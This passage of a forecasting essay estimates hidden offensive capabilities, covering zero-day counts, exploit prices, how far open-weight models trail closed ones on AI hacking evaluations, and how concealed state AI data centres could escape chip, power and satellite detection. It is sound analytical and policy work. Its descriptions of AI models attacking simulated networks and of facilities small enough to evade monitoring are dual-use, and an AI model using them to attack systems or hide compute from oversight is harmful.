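Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before the software's maker had a fix. It counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Its first counts for 2024 and 2023 were 75 and 97, and they rose as old attacks came to light, so the 2025 count will probably rise too.

The published count of zero-days depends on how many attackers use and what share defenders detect. Suppose attackers use 200 zero-days one year and defenders detect 40% of them, then attackers use 160 the next year and defenders detect 55%. The published count rises from 80 to 88 while actual use falls by a fifth. The count is a reliable minimum, so we know attackers used at least 90 zero-days in 2025. But inferring a trend from it requires an estimate of how detection has changed, which hardly anyone has.

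The count of zero-days used in attacks is an even weaker guide to what attackers could do. Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that zero-day use had not visibly risen, although AI models were getting much better at hacking. He attributes this to opportunistic attackers, who still do well with flaws that are years old and won't do extra work until someone forces them to. If he is right, capability could grow for a long time without changing the count.

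Exploit prices are another possible indicator. Brokers who buy exploits and sell them to governments publish what they will pay. In 2019 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a way into an iPhone, and in 2024 it offered $5 million to $7 million. The price may have risen because iPhones became harder to break into, so that fewer people could do it, or because more governments wanted to buy. A forecaster who sees only the price can't tell these explanations apart.

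Brokers occasionally reveal more than their prices. In May 2020 another broker, Zerodium, said it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because too many people were offering them. That is much better evidence of plentiful supply than any price list, since a buyer gains little by falsely claiming a surplus. Price lists are partly advertising. They give the most that a broker might pay, not what it has paid, and an offer of $20 million doesn't prove that anyone has an exploit worth that much to sell.

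Prices are more useful for estimating the minimum capability that a rich but unskilled state could have. At $5 million to $7 million each, a state with $50 million to spend could buy seven to ten iPhone exploits, if sellers had that many. A forecaster shouldn't rule out such a capability just because the state has few good programmers. Forecasters can't use these prices to estimate what the most capable agencies find for themselves, since those flaws never reach the market.

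### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Releasing an open-weight model gives its abilities to everybody with enough computing power, including actors who would never disclose what they can do. The best such model therefore sets a minimum estimate of what most states and many criminal groups can do. Researchers have measured how far these models trail closed ones, whose developers control access, and this gap seems to offer an estimate of how long a closed model's abilities take to become widely available.

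*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need ten years' experience. On these tasks GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released seven months before it in November 2025. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

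The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model on a different set of hacking tasks and got a similar answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, while its general ability matched that of one from December 2025. The same model therefore lagged by about four months in hacking and six in general ability.

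Epoch AI, a research group, measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up slightly from the three months the group found for January 2023 to October 2025. The average is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

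The choice between a four-month and a six-month lag matters for hidden capabilities. The rule that gives four months counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. A model that few people have tested has an uncertain score and meets this threshold more easily, so poor evidence tends to shorten the measured lag.

| Source | Subject | Lag |
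|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general ability | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | hacking | 5.7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability | about 3 months |

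The October figure seems to show the gap in hacking widening again after July, mostly because it counts the months up to the date of the analysis instead of the model's release date. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with the closed models of six to seven months before the analysis. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so at release it was only about four to six months behind, well within the British range.

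A model's lag can be counted up to its release date or up to today, and the two figures can differ considerably. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports both for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on a different general index. It was 64 days behind when its developer released it on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though the model had not changed. The lag at release shows how quickly developers catch up, but the current lag is the one needed to set a floor, because it shows how old the abilities are that anyone can now download.

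#### Why the real gap is probably larger

Most of these tests are public, and a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without making it equally good at anything else. Open-weight models have recently trailed by about four to six months across nine public tests, but by eight to ten months across eight tests with private questions.

GLM-5.2, for example, solved 75% of the problems on a well-known public programming test, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 87%. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, they scored 42% and 61%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

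The lag also depends on how reliable the performance has to be. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on the 32-step network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, but completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. So by July an open-weight developer had a model that could complete the attack, though the best closed models did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who tries twenty times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Independence is more plausible on a test network with no defenders than on a real one, where someone may notice the first failure.

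Open-weight models lag closed ones by somewhat less when two actors spend the same amount of money than when they use the same amount of computing. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI about $6 per task, compared with $15 for the closed model it matched, and models generally do better with a larger budget.

#### Two visible frontiers

All the figures in the table compare one visible frontier with another. The clock starts when a company releases a closed model, or at least announces it, and that company may have been using the model for months already. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons why its estimate may be too low, and Raschka makes the same point. To find how far the public trails the held frontier, a forecaster has to add the time that the best closed models spend unreleased:

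lag behind the held frontier = measured lag + time before release

A measured lag of 5 months plus 3 months of use before release gives a total of 8 months. Forecasters have to estimate the 3 months separately, because comparisons of released models don't show the length of use before release.

Open-weight developers hold models back too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay releasing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. For that short period, Z.ai had a capability that outsiders could not download.

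The measured lags are also subject to right truncation, because they cover only gaps that an open-weight model has already closed. If companies have an ability that is unusually hard to copy, it stays out of the data until somebody copies it, and then appears as one long lag. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

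### The trend in AI hacking ability

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, measured how fast the visible frontier in hacking is moving. Its method rates a task by how long it takes a human expert, and a model by the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier study of this type. To find the 50% length, researchers fit a curve for each model that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

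Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to measure the length of offensive cyber tasks that AI models can handle. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models tested, from February 2026, could handle tasks of about three hours. Open-weight models trailed by 5.7 months, the same as the recent doubling time, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long.

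For a forecaster, the study's most useful result is that the same model completed longer tasks when it was allowed more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That 3.4-fold increase is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling. An agency that uses five times as many tokens as the testers may therefore already have, with the same model, the capability that the public would reach in ten months on the published trend.

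Trends also become unreliable when researchers change the measure. Peters found a task length of only six minutes for the best models in June 2025. Combining that with the three-hour figure from February 2026 would imply that the length doubled about every seven weeks, which neither study supports. Peters used different tests and gave the models a single attempt at each task, so much of the apparent jump comes from the difference in method.

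The smooth trend also gave little warning of what came next. A doubling time of 5.7 months predicts that task length would grow by about 28% from February to April 2026. Instead, the two models that appeared in April made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Progress can average out to a steady rate over two years and still include sudden jumps, and the public may be looking at the period just before one.

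### How the Five Eyes warning has fared

In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. They predicted that the most advanced models would exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence, and said the timeline was months, not years.

The agencies' sentence is almost impossible to score because it doesn't name an event that would have to happen. Many people took it as a forecast that restricted abilities would spread to the public within the year, but the agencies didn't say that. The wording comes from CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, which reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to become broadly available in that time.

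CyberScoop's version can be checked, and it has been fairly accurate. In September, Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the form of GLM-5.3, five months after Anthropic announced its own model. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its restrictions had given defenders time before others caught up. But independent scores broadly support the claim. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165. On general ability, Raschka's figures show that an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by November 4. Nobody has shown the same for hacking, and the leading closed models had reached 171 by October.

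By the autumn, the level of capability reached in April 2026 was almost widely available, but the best abilities at that point were still restricted. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether the reader takes it to mean the April level or the best abilities in the autumn.

The forecast also needed no secret knowledge. Adding a lag of 4 to 7 months to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement gives August to November. CyberScoop noted that the statement cited no classified sources, and agencies with only public data could have written the same thing. The warning is therefore very weak evidence of what the five governments themselves can do.

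Evidence that attackers are using these abilities has come more slowly than evidence that the abilities exist. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. A wave of critical flaw disclosures known as "Black October" came the same month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treated it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosure usually means that someone found a flaw and told the people who could fix it, so the wave is better evidence of the number of capable flaw-finders than of the number of attackers.

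## Drawing conclusions from silence and from staged disclosures

Forecasters can track public tools, prices and open-weight models, but for many suspected hidden programmes they have no leaks, tests or defectors to learn from. For others they have plenty of evidence, but the owner has chosen all of it.

### When silence is evidence

Silence is strong evidence against a programme only if outsiders would probably have noticed one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret programme, and that outsiders would have a 40% chance of detecting it in any year. Leaving false alarms aside, a year without a detection is certain if there is no programme and 60% likely if there is one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6. After one such year, the odds fall from 1:4 to 0.6:4, which is a probability of 13%. After three, the ratio is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the probability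 is about 5%.

Suppose instead that half of such programmes are undetectable, and that outsiders have an 80% chance per year of detecting each of the others. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 40%. But if the programme exists, the chance of three silent years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.504. After three such years, the probability that the programme exists has fallen only to 11%.

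| Silent years | Every programme has a 40% yearly chance of detection | Half are undetectable, the rest have an 80% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% |

The columns differ because they assume different causes of detection. Each year brings a new chance that somebody will defect and expose a programme, whereas satellite photographs miss a programme deep underground every year for the same reason. When detection depends on satellites, outsiders have found almost every programme they ever will by the third year, so they learn almost nothing by waiting longer.

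A forecaster therefore has to ask whether the chances of detection are independent, including among several searchers in the same year. Five agencies studying the same photographs amount to something closer to one search than to five. Searches for hidden data centres have the same problem.

Past cases don't settle the matter because the record leaves out undetected programmes, as it does undetected hacking tools. If half of all programmes are undetectable and the rest have an 80% chance of being detected each year, a researcher who studied the known ones would measure a yearly detection rate of 80%. Applying that rate to every programme would give a 0.2% probability that a programme exists after three silent years, instead of the correct 11%.

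Outsiders learn more from a new detection method than from another year of using the old one. Suppose that after those three years they get a sensor with a 50% yearly chance of catching the programmes that used to be undetectable. One more silent year then lowers the estimate from 11% to about 6%. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a similar case, in which the United States hurried to build a long-range system for detecting a Soviet nuclear test and finished it in time for the first one, in August 1949. Moscow said nothing about the test until President Truman announced it three weeks later, and without the system it might have stayed secret. Before the system worked, seeing no sign of a test was very weak evidence that there hadn't been one.

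Some analysts make the opposite mistake and treat silence as a sign of good concealment, as American agencies did with Iraq in 2002. Silence can raise the estimate only if a detection would lower it, because the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting one. In the example, the forecaster starts the first year at 20%. There is an 8% chance of a detection, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 92% chance of silence, which would lower it to 13%.

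The mistake is tempting because silence does raise the probability that a programme is well hidden *if it exists*. In the example with undetectable programmes, that probability rises from 50% to 99% in three years. Analysts who spend their time imagining an increasingly cunning programme can easily forget that continued silence also makes it less likely to exist.

### When people stop publishing

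Silence is more informative when it follows a period of open publication. By April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He knew the subject well. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounted in The New York Review of Books.

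There was a secret project, but it hadn't caused the silence. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart traces the silence to the physicists themselves. In June 1940 two researchers at Berkeley published a letter that described, without their realising it, the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Within weeks Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who decided what to hold back. The government took no part, and its uranium committee had been nearly inactive that spring. In the autumn of 1940, a Soviet reader who reasoned like Flyorov would have had similar evidence and would have greatly overestimated what the Americans had.

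Silence was also a bad guide to progress. Scientists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but the German project never got close to a bomb. The three silences had in common only that people thought fission might matter in a war.

The likelihood ratio for Flyorov's evidence depends partly on how likely the silence would have been without a bomb project. War work alone would have reduced what the journals published. A wartime note in TIME reported voluntary censorship of all American scientific publications, and said that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little research was still open. According to Igor Golovin, who wrote a biography of the Soviet project's leader, the lack of any American response to Flyorov's own discovery also helped convince the Soviets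 that a bomb was under way. But JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's site that quotes Golovin's remark, points out that the pact between Stalin and Hitler was a good reason not to respond.

Suppose a serious project would have had a 90% chance of removing fission papers from the journals, and that without one, war work and caution would have had a 20% chance of doing the same. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which raises an estimated 30% chance of such a project to 66%. Someone who gives more weight to the general censorship might put the second figure at 45%, which lowers the ratio to 2 and the updated estimate to 46%. A ratio between 2 and 5 seems fair. Evidence of that strength justified looking harder, but hardly a bomb programme in a country fighting for survival.

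Stalin had better evidence than Flyorov's letter, because Soviet spies had obtained a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. The report mattered so much partly because it came from a separate source, while a second reader of the journals Flyorov had read would have added almost nothing.

The censorship still achieved much of what the physicists wanted. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor, and they kept their measurement secret. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. Owners can often keep a result secret even when others can tell that they are hiding something.

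AI companies have also become less open. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Flyorov correctly inferred a secret weapons programme from the lack of fission papers in the *Physical Review*, but a similar inference about AI companies may be wrong.

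A company publishing less than it used to is only weak evidence that it has an internal model far beyond anything public. A company with such a model would publish less perhaps 95% of the time. But the figure might be 85% for a company without one, because its rivals read its papers and hire its staff. A company that has fallen behind also has a reason to publish less, since its papers would show how far behind it is. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, which raises an estimate of 30% to 32%.

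The two cases differ in how much publishing mattered to the people who stopped. Academic physicists in 1940 built their careers on papers, and many hated secrecy on principle. Fermi lost his temper when his colleague Leo Szilard asked him to withhold the carbon figure. It took something unusual to make such people stop publishing. A company with a product to sell normally doesn't publish its research, so the earlier openness was what needed explaining.

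A drop in publication can be stronger evidence of a hidden advance if it is narrower than commercial secrecy would predict. Suppose a company publishes 40 papers a year on one subject and 60 on everything else. If the numbers fall to 20 and 30, the company has probably changed its publication policy. If they fall to 2 and 58 while the people who wrote the 40 papers still work there, something has happened in that subject. The likelihood ratio for a hidden advance might then be about 3, and higher if the subject has no obvious commercial value.

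Anyone who searches for such gaps has to allow for the number of subjects searched. If a subject goes quiet for ordinary reasons in 2% of cases, a search through 50 subjects will turn up one such gap on average. This was less of a problem for Flyorov, who looked only at the field he knew best and had a reason to care about it before he opened the journals.

### What owners choose to show

An owner who discloses a hidden capability chooses when to reveal it, to whom, and which part to show. Mahnken compares American weapons that the government developed openly with ones it hid and later unveiled.

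The United States openly developed the B-1, a bomber built to fly under Soviet radar. Moscow had long spent heavily on air defence, and American planners expected a visible bomber to encourage that spending. The Carter administration cancelled the aircraft in 1977 after four prototypes, partly because of its cost and partly because secret work on stealth aircraft was going well. To outsiders, who couldn't see the better capability being developed, the cancellation looked like a retreat. Even if they had considered a hidden replacement, the cancellation would have been weak evidence for one, since the cost alone could explain it. President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, and it entered service in 1986.

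The F-117 was the first stealth attack aircraft. The American press reported on research into such a plane in 1975, within a year of the first studies. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, announced that the United States was developing stealth technology. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983, but the government kept it secret until November 10, 1988. In the meantime a toy company sold a plastic model of a stealth fighter that looked almost nothing like it. Outsiders thus knew for years that something existed but were wrong about what it was, as they had been with the design of the DES cipher.

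The Pentagon showed the B-2 stealth bomber twelve days after unveiling the F-117. Although the two events looked alike, the F-117 had been in service for five years and the B-2 would not fly for another eight months. B-2 testing continued until 1997. A forecaster who assumed that owners unveil weapons at a fixed stage of development would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

Mahnken may be right that the two unveilings were part of a decades-long effort to make the Soviet Union spend money, but that effort explains their dates poorly. Brown, by his own account, spoke during an election campaign partly to answer critics of the B-1 decision and partly because the programme would soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused its predecessor of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election. An outsider who took either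 date as a message to Moscow would have read too much into it.

The Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984, is the best case for studying a bluff because investigators later examined the records. The Army tried to destroy a mock warhead by flying an interceptor into it. The first three attempts missed, and the Army announced a hit on the fourth. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reports that former officials told the New York Times in 1993 that the Pentagon had rigged the successful test and faked other data to deceive Moscow.

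*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits, but only in the first two tests. The interceptor didn't come close enough in either test for the plan to be used, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth test, the interceptor did hit the target, and the collision destroyed it without help from explosives. But the Pentagon had made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensor to detect, and hadn't told Congress.

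The dramatic accusation was wrong about the test that mattered, but someone who believed the announcement could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The interceptor hit a target that had been made easier to see, once in four attempts. That didn't show whether it could hit an ordinary warhead, let alone one whose owner was trying to hide it. Demonstrations often mislead in this way, because an owner who can choose the conditions doesn't need to fake the result.

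### Discounting bluffs and denials

For a demonstration, the hard part of the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the same thing if the capability isn't real. It helps to split that chance in two:

chance of a false demonstration = chance the owner would want to bluff × chance the bluff would look this good

Jensen and colleagues' crisis model helps explain why an owner might disclose a capability. It describes two rival states with imperfect knowledge of each other's strength. A state reveals a weapon as a substitute for force when it is much stronger than its rival and the rival hasn't noticed. When the two are about equal, a state reveals a weapon to make a reckless opponent reconsider. A state whose army has done badly in another war reveals one to repair its reputation. In December 2024, Jensen expected Russia, after its losses in Ukraine, to show off new weapons more than the United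 States would.

The model is a theoretical argument about rational states, illustrated with invented crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so it isn't evidence of how often states behave this way. Mahnken doubts that revealing a weapon in a crisis achieves much, because it is unlikely to outweigh the politics behind the conflict. The model's conditions are still useful for judging motives. A state much stronger than its rival has little need to invent a weapon, while one that needs to repair its reputation wants to be believed whether or not the weapon works.

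A state's motive to bluff matters most when its evidence is easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a state has a new missile, and a 60% chance that it would show the missile if it had one. The state has just lost a battle, so the chance that it would want to bluff if it had no missile is also 60%. If it shows a computer animation, which anyone can make, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the estimate stays at 30%. If it flies the missile where its rival's radar can follow it, and the chance of faking that is 5%, the ratio is 0.6/(0.6 × 0.05) = 20 and the estimate rises to 90%. For a strong state with only a 10% chance of wanting to bluff, even the animation has a ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and raises the estimate to 72%.

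When President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in March 2018, he used animations. The animations were almost no evidence that the weapons worked, though the speech was decent evidence that Russia wanted others to think they did. Even a display of real aircraft can mislead. In 1955 the Soviet air force staged a flypast to make its few heavy bombers look like many more, which may have contributed to American overestimates of that force.

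Owners can also reveal real capabilities to mislead. Mahnken suggests showing off weapons that are about to become obsolete, and abandoned projects, so that a rival spends money countering something nobody will build. The forecaster should then believe that the demonstrated capability is real but doubt that it reflects the owner's plans.

Denials need the same treatment. A government with a secret programme will deny having one perhaps 95% of the time, and a government without one will do so 98% of the time. The ratio of these is 0.97, which lowers an estimate of 30% to 29%. A denial becomes informative when it would be risky for the government if false. For example, a government might let inspectors go anywhere at short notice 50% of the time if it has nothing to hide and 10% of the time if it has a programme. If it does let them in, the ratio is 0.2 and the estimate falls from 30% to 8%.

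The NSA and CIA refused to confirm or deny when reporters asked about Fast16. This response keeps the likelihood ratio at exactly 1 only if an agency always gives it, including about things it didn't do. If an agency usually denies false stories but declines to comment on one, the refusal is evidence that the story is true.

A short procedure covers most of these cases:

1. List who gains from your believing the claim, and who gains from your doubting it.
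2. Ask what it would cost to produce the same evidence if the claim were false, including the cost of getting caught.
3. Write down the likelihood ratio before reading the details.

In June 1984 the Army announced that its fourth missile defence test had hit the target, after three misses. Missile defence officials wanted money from Congress, and the Pentagon wanted to influence arms control talks with Moscow, so both had a motive to exaggerate. Explosives on the target could fake a hit inexpensively, but everyone involved would have had to stay silent, and exposure would have damaged the United States' reputation for advanced technology. A forecaster might estimate that the Army would announce a hit 95% of the time if the test had succeeded and 20% of the time if it had failed. The announcement would then be 4.75 times as likely after a success as after a failure, so a forecaster who had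 given the fourth attempt a 30% chance of success would raise that to 67%.

The third step is needed because the owner supplies the details. A film of the target blowing up would have made the announcement far more vivid, but the owner could have produced almost the same film by putting an explosive charge on the target. The forecaster should raise the ratio afterwards only for details that a bluffer would struggle to supply, such as another party's radar track of the collision.

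## Estimating undeclared state AI projects from chips, power and people

A state's secret project to train a large AI model is harder to hide than a hacking tool, which its owner can keep on a memory stick and reveal at any time or never. The project needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, as much electricity as a town, and staff who know what the chips are for. Outsiders can look for it without the state's help because somebody sold the chips and somebody supplies the power. But they will find only the project's inputs, which are a limited guide to what the model can do.

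### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make leading AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the memory these chips need, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate total production fairly well, but they know much less about where the chips go.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located only 15%, about 3 million, in identified facilities. Epoch AI searched only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the 15% probably understates how many chips could be located. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed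 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined search could trace most of these 4.5 million too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

The estimate is given in chips, but the total is probably in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI elsewhere treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. The final million is also a judgment about what a better search would find, and nobody has done that search. A more cautious forecaster could use 3.36 million, the amount Epoch AI traced neither to a named company nor to China.

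A number of chips gives a ceiling on the computing that a hidden project could have done:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 100,000 chips could therefore do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

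AI companies no longer publish such figures for their best models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The table uses Grok 4 for comparison, though the largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger. The power column is based on the maximum draw of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, 10.2 kilowatts, and leaves out cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
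|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | 3.5 × 10^27 | 7 |
| 3,360,000 | 4,300 MW | 1.2 × 10^28 | 23 |

The estimates in the last two rows are far too high for any real project, because they assume one state gathered every missing chip in the world and made them work together. The missing chips almost certainly have many owners.

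This ceiling is also too low in one respect, because it covers only chips that outsiders have lost track of. If a state can give orders to companies, it can use their known chips too. A forecaster who has traced a cluster to a Chinese cloud company still doesn't know what the company is running on it this month. The million missing chips limit how large a secret data center could be, but a secret project could use any chips the state can reach, except those its companies are visibly using for something else. Hardly anyone has good figures for that total.

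### Chips that smugglers moved

How much computing power the Chinese state can reach depends partly on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China in breach of US export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated this number in two ways. First, they started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. They guessed, partly from how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, that such cases make up about a quarter of the real total, and possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%. After discounting for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, they got a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers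 in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells, and got about 700,000.

Like the correction for undiscovered hacking tools, the first method is weak because it relies on a guess about the share found. The known cases also vary greatly in size. Two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89% of the 282,000. Another case as large as Megaspeed's would raise the known count by about 40%.

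The combined range is narrower than the range from either method because averaging two estimates cancels some of their errors. This assumes the errors are independent, but they are only partly so, because both methods use several of the same cases. The two earlier public estimates also offer little independent support. Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on one of them, which was also the starting point for the other. The true range is probably somewhat wider than the published one.

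Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself gives about 1.9 million. If a Chinese project could use all of them for 100 days, it could do about 6.4 × 10^27 operations, or thirteen times the figure for Grok 4, but no other work in the country that needs such chips could run during that time. Smuggled chips are weak evidence that such a project exists. Grey-market sellers have to find customers, and journalists have interviewed some of them. Much of this trade therefore looks like ordinary companies buying what they can't get legally.

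### Finding the buildings

A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts and turn nearly all of it into heat. The equipment that supplies this power and removes the heat makes large data centres recognisable from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes very large main halls with flat, often pale roofs, beside rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and cooling equipment with big round fans. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These features are visible at a resolution of about 50 centimetres, and commercial imagery costs from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Epoch AI combines such images with building permits and company documents.

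Forecasters can also use images to check what an owner announces. FAS compared pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' public statements, and found that the statements didn't always match the visible activity. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, had argued in 2024 that satellite pictures are of limited use because they don't show the number or type of chips in a building, or how much power it is using. FAS accepts that pictures can't show the chips, but thinks they allow a broad estimate of a site's capacity. These views can both be right, because a broad estimate is enough to tell a 130-megawatt site from a 13-megawatt one, which is most of what a forecaster needs for the table above.

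Facilities seem to be reliably detectable only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this limit to cooling, because owners generally install cooling towers or large water-cooled plants above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI facility needs only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is unusual enough to notice. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

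The direct evidence for the limit is a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to locate a threshold very precisely. The test also measured only whether the program recognises a data centre in a picture. Finding the right picture seems harder, even in the United States, where builders file permits and local newspapers complain about the noise. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites there will be too obscure for any news story, rumour or database to mention, and that many centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

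Electricity records have a similar problem. An AI facility draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for a team of analysts to check one at a time, but the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. For a state project, the state may well own the utility that holds the records.

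All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Intelligence agencies have better sensors than the public and probably do better, but how much better is secret.

### Paper and people

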